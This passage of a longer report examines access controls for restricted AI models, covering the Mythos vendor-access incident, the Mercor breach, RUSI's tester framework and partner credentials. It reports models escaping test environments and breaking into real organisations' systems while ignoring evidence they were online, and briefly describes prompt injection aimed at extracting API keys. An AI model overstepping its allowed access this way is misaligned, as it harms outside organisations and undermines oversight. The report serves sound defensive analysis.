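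Writers also disagree about what the group guessed. The Next Web says it was a web address. Shane Fry of the security firm RunSafe told Alger that the users had reportedly succeeded "by just changing a model name". Both may describe the same thing, because software often names the model in the address or in the request it sends there. Kyars (2026) went through the evidence step by step in the blog post *Mythos* and found no credible public source for the actual address or name.

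SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* attributes to an Anthropic spokesperson the claim that the breach "has been contained within" the vendor environment. Anthropic reportedly said only that it had found no evidence that the breach extended beyond that environment. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported on 23 April that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had access, whereas "contained" might suggest that Anthropic had shut it out.

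| Element of the story | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor environment | Anthropic confirmed it |
| There was no evidence of effects beyond that environment | Anthropic stated it in April, early in its investigation |
| The group had access to Mythos Preview | Bloomberg reported it, after a live demonstration |
| Access began on 7 April | Bloomberg reported it from its source |
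| The group used a contract worker's permissions and guessed the location with the help of the Mercor leak | Bloomberg reported it from the same source |
| The group avoided cybersecurity tasks and could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg reported it from the same source |
| The group used shared credentials | PitchBook wrote it; the Bloomberg extracts do not establish it |
| The system did not check whether this worker was entitled to use Mythos | Kyars inferred it |

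### Which safeguard would have stopped it

Kyars argues that the group's guess mattered only because permissions were too loose. In his reading, the system granted model access to a whole vendor environment or evaluation account, so anyone already inside could use Mythos once they knew where it was. Checking whether each person was entitled to use the model would have stopped the worker's request, even if the guess was correct.

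This is an inference, but it fits the reported facts well. A worker assigned to test Mythos would presumably have been told where to find it. The group had to guess, which suggests that the worker had not been given that job. Anthropic may still have approved the whole contractor for Mythos, and the contractor may have told only some of its staff. In that case, only a check on the individual, not the firm, would have helped.

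The check also depends on what the developer has approved. If Anthropic had given this worker a general right to evaluate unreleased models, a server that checked that right correctly would still have allowed the request. This is a serious possibility because the group reportedly had access to many other unreleased models, which suggests a broad permission rather than a launch-day mistake. In that case, the missing safeguard would have been a narrower right, limited to the models in the worker's current assignment. The server would also have had to enforce that limit, because a contract alone would not have blocked the request.

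A login that expired with the worker's assignment would have been enough if the assignment was over, but would have made no difference if the person was still evaluating models for the contractor. This safeguard is therefore less certain to have worked than the entitlement check.

The hardest version to stop is an approved Mythos user lending a login to friends, who would then pass the check. To stop this, the system would also have to tie the login to a device or detect the same account in use from several places. Nothing published so far establishes that this happened.

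Earlier detection would not have kept the group out on 7 April, but it could have shortened the two weeks of access that followed. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart for *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that Anthropic can "log and track model use" and should therefore be able to stop unauthorised access. Hart concluded that the company had not monitored the model closely enough, especially since so few organisations were supposed to have it.

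A filter that searches for hacking requests would probably have missed the unauthorised users, who built simple websites partly to avoid detection. Anthropic could have caught them at their first request, whatever it contained, by comparing accounts with the list of approved users. This check works only if the logs identify individuals. If all of a contractor's staff appear under one name and some of them are allowed to test the model, an unauthorised user's requests look like additional testing.

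The group may also have left traces before it succeeded. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) says the group tried several ways to gain access after the announcement. Since its members were using the model that same day, the failed attempts must have come within hours of each other. If some attempts involved requests to Anthropic or the vendor for models that did not exist, a simple alarm on repeated errors might have detected them. Bloomberg's extracts do not say whether any attempts involved such requests.

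Anthropic was also slow to detect a separate incident in April, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to a real system from an evaluation environment run by another firm. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did better in October, when it noticed some of Cathedral's activity in its business software before the startup reported it. Both of the intrusions that Anthropic missed in April involved environments run by other companies, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

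On the public evidence, checking each person's entitlement against a narrow list of approvals would have been the safeguard most likely to stop the incident. It would have worked on the first day, whether or not the worker's contract was still running. It is less clear who should have applied it. The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance, because the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. If the vendor forwarded everyone's requests under one key, only the vendor could have checked individuals, but Anthropic could have refused to offer Mythos through such an environment.

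### Why a hard-to-guess address is not a safeguard

A less predictable name would have slowed down someone guessing the address, but Anthropic would still have needed other protections. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) includes "non-predictable endpoints" in a long list of recommended measures, alongside strong authentication and limits on the number of requests.

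Addresses that follow a format are easy to find by guessing. If the format leaves three parts to guess, with 10, 20 and 30 plausible values, there are 6,000 possible addresses, and a program that tries one every second will get through them all in 100 minutes. Guessing was even easier on 7 April, because Anthropic had just announced the model's name.

A developer could use a long random string in the address instead. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But the address is unlikely to stay secret, because everyone who uses the model legitimately has to know it or use software that contains it. It ends up in instructions, configuration files and logs, and sometimes in code that a programmer publishes by mistake. The users on Discord had bots searching for such mistakes. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security,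 told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos.

A secret address is in effect a password that all users share. It does not identify who is making a request, and the developer cannot cancel it for one person without moving the model to a new address for everyone. A personal credential identifies its user, and the developer can cancel it without affecting anyone else. Kyars's test is that someone who correctly guesses the address of a sensitive system should get an error message or a call from the security team. If the design passes, the developer can use predictable names. Anthropic also had warning that its address format was no longer secret because, as Hart points out, the Mercor breach was known before Mythos came out.

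### How serious it was

There is a reasonable case for treating the incident as minor. Kyars calls it "mostly a permissions bug with better branding", and one expert quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) found it "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". By the available accounts, a few enthusiasts who were curious about the model used it to make simple websites. Nobody has reported that they attacked anyone or copied the weights, so the only known harm is unauthorised use.

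The evidence of the group's restraint is weak because it comes from the group itself. Even if their account is true, it shows only that these particular users behaved well. The harm was small because of the prompts they chose to enter, and no control that Anthropic has described would have limited them to those prompts.

*Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a post on the blog Daring Fireball, argues the opposing view. If Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the post argues, letting a Discord group use it was a colossal mistake, and there is no reason to assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not get in too. If the access was no big deal, Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. This second claim doesn't follow, because a model that is very dangerous when an attacker uses it can be harmless when someone uses it to make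 a website. The lack of damage is therefore weak evidence about the model's abilities.

The first half is stronger, if limited to what attackers could have done. The group needed one cooperative contract worker and some leaked information. An intelligence agency could pay or threaten a worker and buy or steal the information. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that the case shows how many people could do something similar without sophisticated means, and that some of the others who would want such a model have a lot of money. The effort involved puts the operation near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers.

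Such an attacker would also have got much more out of the same two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by the morning. Hacking requests might have triggered alarms that building websites did not. But a contractor evaluating a model known for its hacking skills may have good reason to send such requests, so an intruder using that contractor's environment could have looked like a tester.

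Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". There is no public evidence for this, but that is not very reassuring, because the Discord group became known only after its source showed the model to a reporter. A spy would have avoided doing that, and Anthropic is not known to have spotted the group before Bloomberg did.

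Lindner also thought a leak was bound to happen as Anthropic admitted more companies. That is a fair concern about partners, but it does not explain this case, because the reported route went through a contractor's right to evaluate models and might have existed even if Anthropic had approved no partners. A developer that reviews only its list of partners would have missed this route.

The incident seems to have done little harm, as far as is known, but to have exposed a serious weakness. Anthropic could reduce the remaining doubt with its own logs and the vendor's. If the logs identify individual users, they should show whether the group kept to harmless tasks and whether anyone else reached Mythos in the same way.

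## Data suppliers and outside testers

The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly had help from a leak at Mercor, a data supplier with no known part in running the model. AI developers pay Mercor for people who write and check training material. Outside testers also learn about models long before the public does.

### Why competitors use the same firms

A developer that wants its model to get better at contract law needs lawyers to write good answers and mark the model's attempts. A data company recruits and manages them. The lawyers need instructions that show what the developer is trying to improve, and they may need to see answers from its unreleased models. The developer could hire them directly but would have little for them to do after the project ended. A data company can move them to a competitor's project, which is cheaper for everyone but leaves several developers'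 plans in one company's files.

Outside testers need access to unreleased models to find dangers before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using outsiders, who can confirm a company's safety claims, catch what its own staff have missed and give the public more reason to believe the results. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to model versions without safeguards where appropriate.

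Few organisations can do this testing well. One is Irregular, a security startup with offices in Israel and the US, which builds simulated company networks and measures how well a model can attack them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a developer typically wants results from at least thousands of simulated runs within 48 to 72 hours. A tester can meet that deadline only if most of its scenarios are ready in advance, so it makes sense to reuse them for several customers. A mistake in one scenario can then affect all of those customers.

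### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, free software that lets a program send requests to many AI models in one format. The attackers had published harmful versions of LiteLLM that copied passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. These versions were available for only a few hours. LiteLLM's maintainers said they believed the attackers had used Trivy, a security scanner in use by the project, to gain the ability to publish them. Mercor told TechCrunch it was one of thousands of companies affected.

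The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and contractor records. Mercor declined at the time to say whether this claim was connected to LiteLLM, or whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data. The evidence for the entry point is therefore Mercor's own statement, and the figure for the size of the theft comes from Lapsus$, which was seeking money.

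The breach gave at least three developers reason to worry. Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected. The known consequence for Anthropic, reported by Bloomberg, is that the breach revealed the format of its model addresses.

Mercor was the developers' supplier, the free component LiteLLM was a fourth party, and the Trivy scanner was one step further away. A developer that had carefully checked Mercor's own security might still not have known that LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy.

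### The Surge AI document

Another data company, Surge AI, exposed information about Anthropic without being attacked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, mentions the incident. Business Insider found in July 2025 that Surge AI had left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites Surge AI's workers should use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models (adjust the trained models with further examples). Business Insider reported no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

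Hurel and colleagues classify this as access persistence because an attacker who found the folder could have kept returning to it. It looks more like accidental exposure, because the problem was an unprotected folder rather than a permission that was no longer needed. A regular search for publicly visible files might therefore have helped, but closing old accounts would not have.

A competitor could use a list of websites to learn which sources Anthropic considered useful, and someone who wanted to corrupt the model's training could use it to choose which sites to tamper with.

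### What a naming habit gives away

Suppose a data company gives workers instructions for comparing two unreleased models, each labelled with a family name, a version number and the month of training. If a thief steals the instructions a year later, the developer probably still uses the same naming rule, even if both models are gone. When the developer announces a new model family, the thief has only the version and month to guess. These details can also make a request to log in on a fake page more convincing, as stolen sales records can.

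After a breach, a company can replace its passwords in a day or two. Changing a naming system takes more work, because every program and instruction that refers to a model has to change too. Companies may also see little reason to do this, since a name alone does not let anyone in. But the Mythos case suggests that a name can be the last thing needed by someone who already has some access.

Hurel and colleagues list a model's name among the things a tester can have at the lowest level of access. This is reasonable, since testers have to tell the software which model they want. But Hurel and colleagues also warn that attackers can use low-risk access to prepare for something more serious. As a precaution, the developer could give each supplier its own code name for a model, which would work only with that supplier's credentials. A leaked name would then be useless on its own, and the developer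 would know which supplier had lost it.

### RUSI's framework for outside testers

The RUSI framework is an attempt to match the access a tester receives to the risks it creates. It uses three levels of access:

- With black-box access (level 1), the tester can send requests and read the answers, but receives only basic documentation.
- With grey-box access (level 2), the tester also gets a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The tester may be able to fine-tune the model too.
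- With white-box access (level 3), the tester can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

Deeper access to a model allows better tests but also exposes more to theft. A tester who sees only the model's answers may misjudge why it gave them, and can try only a small share of the possible questions.

Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of risk and an eighth, weaponisation, which they treat as a possible result of the others. Their matrix rates each type of access, from asking questions to using the machines the model runs on, against all eight. A rating is high if the type of access is a main way of carrying out the threat, medium if it helps substantially, and low if its contribution is small or indirect.

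This is the row for "query and inference", the access a tester has when it sends requests to a model and studies the output:

| Risk | What it means | Rating | How it could happen through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy | Medium | They collect many answers and train an imitation on them |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | Low | They map the model's abilities by probing it |
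| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Not applicable | Queries leave the model unchanged |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | They study which requests the model refuses |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do harm | Medium | They spread a jailbreak that works |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals information by mistake | Low | A tester discloses a weakness in the safeguards |
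| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a tester's means of access | Medium | Testers share a login or store it badly |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts or exceeds its approval | Medium | An API key keeps working after the job |

A developer might give a testing firm two weeks of query access to an unreleased model. Based on the high rating, the developer should probably worry most about the firm's records of successful jailbreaks, because a thief could later use them against the public version. Based on the medium ratings in the last two rows, the developer might also issue individual logins that expire after two weeks. The framework pairs its ratings with controls like these, some technical and some contractual.

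The row is less convincing for a model in a managed access programme. Hurel and colleagues conclude that query access is among the least risky types overall, but when a model is restricted because it is good at hacking, the developer is trying to limit who can send it requests. An intruder who can query a version without safeguards doesn't need the weights or a jailbreak. By Hurel and colleagues' own definition, weaponisation through queries should then arguably rate as high, since sending requests is the main way to carry it out.

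The ratings are based on expert judgement, not incident counts. The report draws on 39 experts and on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, whose participants included developers, testers and security specialists. It calls the ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how much access testers get, supported the project. The report states that it does not necessarily represent Google's views.

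One of the framework's examples involves the deepest level of access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the full LLaMA model, including its weights. Somebody then published it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, where anyone could copy it. The framework classifies this as accidental exposure, because Meta did not intend it and had not protected the model adequately. But whoever uploaded the files presumably did so on purpose, so better file handling at Meta would have addressed only part of the problem.

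The framework concentrates on attacks and mistakes by people. It treats misbehaviour by the model itself as a separate category and gives it less attention. Two months after the framework was published, several developers disclosed incidents that combined a human mistake with misbehaviour by a model.

### Models that left their test environments

Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated network and asking it to find a hidden piece of information. The model's safeguards against hacking requests are usually off during these tests, so only the simulation's isolation protects everyone outside it.

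On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team had noticed the activity and begun to contain it before the announcement, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Nothing published connects Irregular to this incident.

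The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In August, while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

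All four incidents took place in tests Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected. Neither company noticed until July, so the known incidents span about six months. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the time of that report.

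Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had done something similar. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) explained that Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real domain. One of OpenAI's models broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

The evidence about Meta is thinner. According to EDRM (2026), a legal-technology group, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator caused an incident with a Muse Spark model, but EDRM added a caveat about the sourcing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identified the evaluator as Irregular and reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

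The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. It recorded 19 actions that went beyond the test. Two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by models from another developer. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 was involved.

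| Incident | Why the model could reach outside systems | Irregular's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | They exploited an unknown flaw in an isolated environment | None reported |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake | Built the environment and chose the target's name |
| Four incidents with Anthropic models | The same mistake, which Anthropic had not checked for | Built the environments and the scenarios |
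| Meta model | A misconfiguration by the evaluator, according to press reports | Ran the test, according to Semafor |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models at AISI | AISI allowed internet access on purpose | None reported |

### Who was responsible

Irregular has accepted that it made the set-up error. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Lahav also said that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, which can only mean the day somebody noticed it.

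Irregular's written account is less clear. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says that the developers' later disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents, but Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two accounts are consistent if Irregular means the scenario with the badly chosen name. That scenario affected several customers, and models from more than one developer attacked the same real domain. But it does not explain Anthropic's other incidents, which share only the open internet connection with it, so the connection was the more basic fault.

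Anthropic shares the responsibility. It wrote the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. It didn't check that the environment was sealed, and it mostly reviewed samples of the records after the tests. In July it described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies. At the end of August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

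The models' behaviour also played a part. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, with the set-up more at fault than the model. It withdrew this judgement after finding that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Developers need effective isolation because they cannot yet rely on a model to stop itself.

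Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and every record of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity. Anthropic's figures also show a low rate, with six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This explains well why nobody found the attacks by reading records, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the open connection. Any internet traffic from an environment that is supposed to be sealed is a sign of trouble, whatever the model is doing. An alarm on that traffic would have been simple to set up, provided both companies had agreed that the environment should be sealed.

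AISI gave the models more freedom than Anthropic thought it was giving its own, but AISI was watching the network. It began its tests on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour.

These incidents are an unusual kind of failure for managed access. No outsider is known to have used the models or copied their weights, and Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. Every person involved was entitled to use the models. Even so, models of the kind that developers restrict to prevent intrusions broke into the systems of organisations with no connection to the tests.

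### Shared suppliers as a common point of failure

A shared supplier can fail several developers at once, as the cases of Irregular and Mercor show. Irregular's customers used a scenario containing the same mistake, and one breach at Mercor put information from competing developers at risk. A developer that looked only at its own relationship with the supplier would not have seen either problem. Anthropic and OpenAI might each have considered Irregular a small, specialised dependency, without taking into account that it was also testing their main competitors' most dangerous models.

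Sharing a supplier also has advantages. OpenAI learned about its incident at Irregular only after Anthropic had found its own, and the warning took two days to arrive. If the two developers had used different testers, OpenAI might not have known to look. Using separate testers would also spread the work among less experienced firms, some of which would make mistakes.

A shared supplier is most useful as an early warning if it can tell one customer about a problem it found through another, but confidentiality makes this harder. Irregular held back its public account until the customers concerned had made their own statements. It now wants rules, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as records of what a model did.

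Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions. By default, testers must run these tests in a hardened environment with no internet access, and verify this before every evaluation. They must keep API keys outside the environment so that neither the model nor an intruder in the environment can get them. Their instructions must state what the model is forbidden to do, rather than what it supposedly cannot do. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond its limits. Anthropic says it follows these practices internally and is preparing similar ones for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

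### Assessors inside the developer

Another response is to bring the testers into the developer's offices to work on its equipment, where the developer can see what they do and cut off their access directly. The testers may also learn far more than they would working remotely.

Until recently, outside testers mostly worked remotely. METR (2026), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June. OpenAI provided the final version, another with fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

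Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late. It says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it was arguing for its own role. Its point about timing is still sound, because a test shortly before release cannot prevent harm that a model does during development.

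In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show that information to an evaluator who then publishes conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. In a separate agreement, it gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate the test-environment incidents.

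OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, with access only to what their assignment covers (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

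The restrictions make sense for security because they apply least privilege to assessors, limiting what a spy could learn by recruiting one. But an assessor who sees only what the developer has chosen to show may miss important evidence. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the decisive records were in a batch that the company did not know it had overlooked. It found them because it was preparing material for an outsider. This is a single example, but it is direct evidence that outside scrutiny can uncover a security failure that internal review has missed.

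Secrecy also limits what the public gets from deeper access. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know both of these things. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way.

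On balance, embedded assessment seems more secure than sending an unreleased model to a tester's own environment. Six more people in a company's offices slightly increase the insider risk that the company already has to manage for its own staff. A remote tester adds another network and set of credentials, along with suppliers that the developer may never have heard of. Embedding does not suit every test, though. Irregular's simulated networks are specialised products, and a developer that wants to use them has to connect its model to them or copy them into its own systems.

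Embedding does not end the dependence on shared firms either. METR is now an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using company equipment can keep each company's files out of the other's reach, but METR's staff will remember what they have seen. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address assessors who later work for a competitor. They offer less protection against a foreign intelligence service that approaches an assessor during the work.

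## Partner organisations and their customers

Partners use restricted models from their own offices and machines, and each decides which of its people and programs get access. Embedded assessors, by contrast, see a developer's secrets on the developer's own computers.

### The life of a credential

Suppose a bank joins OpenAI's Daybreak to check its payment code. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, two kinds of administrator control access separately once OpenAI has approved the bank. One switches Daybreak on for particular people, who log in to the bank's workspace. The other switches it on for a project, which programs reach through the API. Neither setting affects the other, so a bank that reviews only its list of users could miss a project that still has access.

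The bank's analyst logs in through single sign-on, while a program uses an API key that belongs to a project. The project's settings determine what the key can do, no matter who holds it.

The analyst's login is only as safe as the bank's login system. OpenAI requires people who join Daybreak on their own to register a physical security key, a small device that helps defeat fake login pages. Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. This is practical for a bank that already has such a system, but the attestation is only a promise, and a flaw in the bank's login software could still let an attacker reach the model.

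The bank has to store the API key where its programs can read it without human help, because OpenAI supports running its models inside the automated pipeline that tests and releases a company's software, often unattended. The safest common arrangement is a secrets manager, which keeps keys encrypted and releases them only to approved programs. Programmers in a hurry also paste keys into scripts, settings files and chat messages, and somebody could steal or publish any of these copies.

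AI agents make it harder to store keys safely. An agent that checks code reads text written by many people, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. If the agent can also read the key, those instructions might get it to reveal the key. Anthropic's new rule requires outside testers to keep keys out of the test environment, and following it would help protect partners against this attack too.

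Subcontractors make it harder to determine who may use the key. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract that organisations accept when they apply, limits access to the customer's own "personnel" with a valid need for it. Customers may not share credentials with third parties unless OpenAI agrees in writing. A consultancy that asks for the bank's key is clearly a third party, but a contract programmer who works alongside the bank's staff and uses a bank login is harder to classify, because the addendum does not define "personnel". The terms for government customers are clearer, and allow contractors to use the model only to support the approved government work.

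The contract makes the bank responsible for everything done with its credentials and requires it to tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. But if a subcontractor runs the bank's software pipeline, the key may be stored on the subcontractor's machines. OpenAI would see requests from the bank's project and might not know that another company was involved.

Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep the bank's prompts or the model's answers. The bank has to request it separately for the exact organisation and endpoint it uses. Even then, the arrangement covers only OpenAI's copy. The bank may have other copies on the analyst's laptop, in the pipeline's logs and in its programmers' bug tracker, which far more people may be able to read than can use the model.

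Delinea, which sells software that stores and controls passwords for privileged accounts, has described a more careful arrangement. It joined Project Glasswing to look for flaws in its own code. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security*, the company treats Mythos like any other privileged account. It gives the model limited, temporary access, logs that access, and runs the model in an isolated environment with no customer data. This description comes from Delinea itself, and few other partners have published a similar one.

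When the bank's analyst leaves, closing their login should end their personal access, but someone has to remember to close it. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* advises companies to set up a formal process for granting and removing access to AI models. Closing the login would not necessarily cancel an API key used by a pipeline, because the key does not depend on anyone's employment. If the analyst could have copied the key, the bank should create a new one, update every program that uses the old one, and then cancel the old one. A bank that has lost track of those programs will be tempted to leave the old key active, because cancelling it might break something.

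OpenAI limits this risk for its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber. By default, API requests to the model must come from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a former employee could not simply use a copied key from home. Daybreak may also still be switched on in an old project after a customer moves its work to a new one, and OpenAI tells administrators to confirm whether it should be removed.

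### Direct use and the partner programme

As a direct user, the bank may use Daybreak only for its own internal security work. OpenAI prohibits direct users from reselling access, building the model into a product or passing other people's requests through their account. Direct users may test systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

A firm that wants to sell security services based on the model has to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI launched the programme in June 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. In August, OpenAI extended it to its more specialised cyber models, with 16 participants including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco.

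OpenAI lets these firms use the model in two ways. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a limited feature of its software, such as one that explains security alerts. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results.

| | Direct use | Product integration | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what sends the requests | The organisation's own staff and programs | The partner's product, often in response to something a customer does | The partner's trained staff |
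| Whose systems the model works on | The organisation's own, or others it has permission to test | Mainly customers' | Mainly customers' |
| What customers receive | Nothing | Selected output inside the product | Findings, fixes and advice |
| Who holds the credentials | The organisation | The partner | The partner |

In both kinds of partnership, access to the model "remains with the approved partner", according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The safeguards depend on the work and can include identity checks, an agreed scope for testing, logging, monitoring and human oversight, but OpenAI does not promise all of these for every engagement.

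Managed services are probably better than product integrations at stopping a dishonest customer, because a trained person sees each job and can ask why the customer wants it done. But they require more people to have logins, whereas a product integration can run with a single key that hardly anyone at the partner sees. Since a product integration may send requests all day with nobody judging whether they make sense, its safety depends on how tightly the partner has limited the feature.

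### What customers can and cannot reach

A customer of a Daybreak partner is not supposed to log in to the model, hold a key for it or send it requests directly. This improves security. If a security firm uses the model to serve 500 companies, only one organisation holds credentials for the model, instead of 501. An intruder who steals a password from one of the 500 might get into the firm's product, but would not get direct access to the model.

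Customers can still influence what the model does, because their material goes into the prompt. A customer could submit a file for scanning with instructions for the model hidden in it. If the product passes on whatever the model writes, the customer might get answers the partner never meant to provide. Getting such answers is much harder if the product returns only the location of a flaw and a suggested fix, in a fixed format. This is presumably why OpenAI requires partners to offer "curated outputs".

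A customer can also lie about what it owns. Someone who has stolen a company's source code could submit it to a scanning product as their own and get a list of its flaws. The developer restricted the model partly because it could not tell whether users owned the code they called theirs, and the partner now has the same problem with its customers. The partner can check that a customer controls a website by asking the customer to place a particular file on it. Ownership of source code is harder to check, because a thief has the same files as the owner.

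Fourth parties remain a security risk even when they have no credentials, because sensitive data passes through them. The customer receives a report on its own weaknesses, which an intruder in its email can read. The partner may keep customers' code with a cloud host, discuss findings through help-desk software and send some of the checking to a subcontractor. The 2025 theft of customer records through the sales chatbot Drift showed that one such product can expose many companies.

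### Weights passed on

Customers and other approved users have lost control of AI models in several ways since 2023. Similar mistakes could happen with models restricted for their hacking capabilities, although the best-documented cases involve other models.

| Type of failure | Case | What outsiders could get | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights passed on | Meta's LLaMA, 2023, and a Mistral model, 2024 | A copy of the model | Meta called its case a leak, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the other |
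| Access shared on purpose | OpenAI's Sora, 2024 | Use of the model for about three hours | OpenAI confirmed that it had paused access |
| Keys published by accident | xAI, 2025 | Use of at least 52 models | A security consultant examined the key |
| Keys stolen and resold | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, made public in 2025 | Use of models with altered safeguards | Microsoft described it in connection with a lawsuit |

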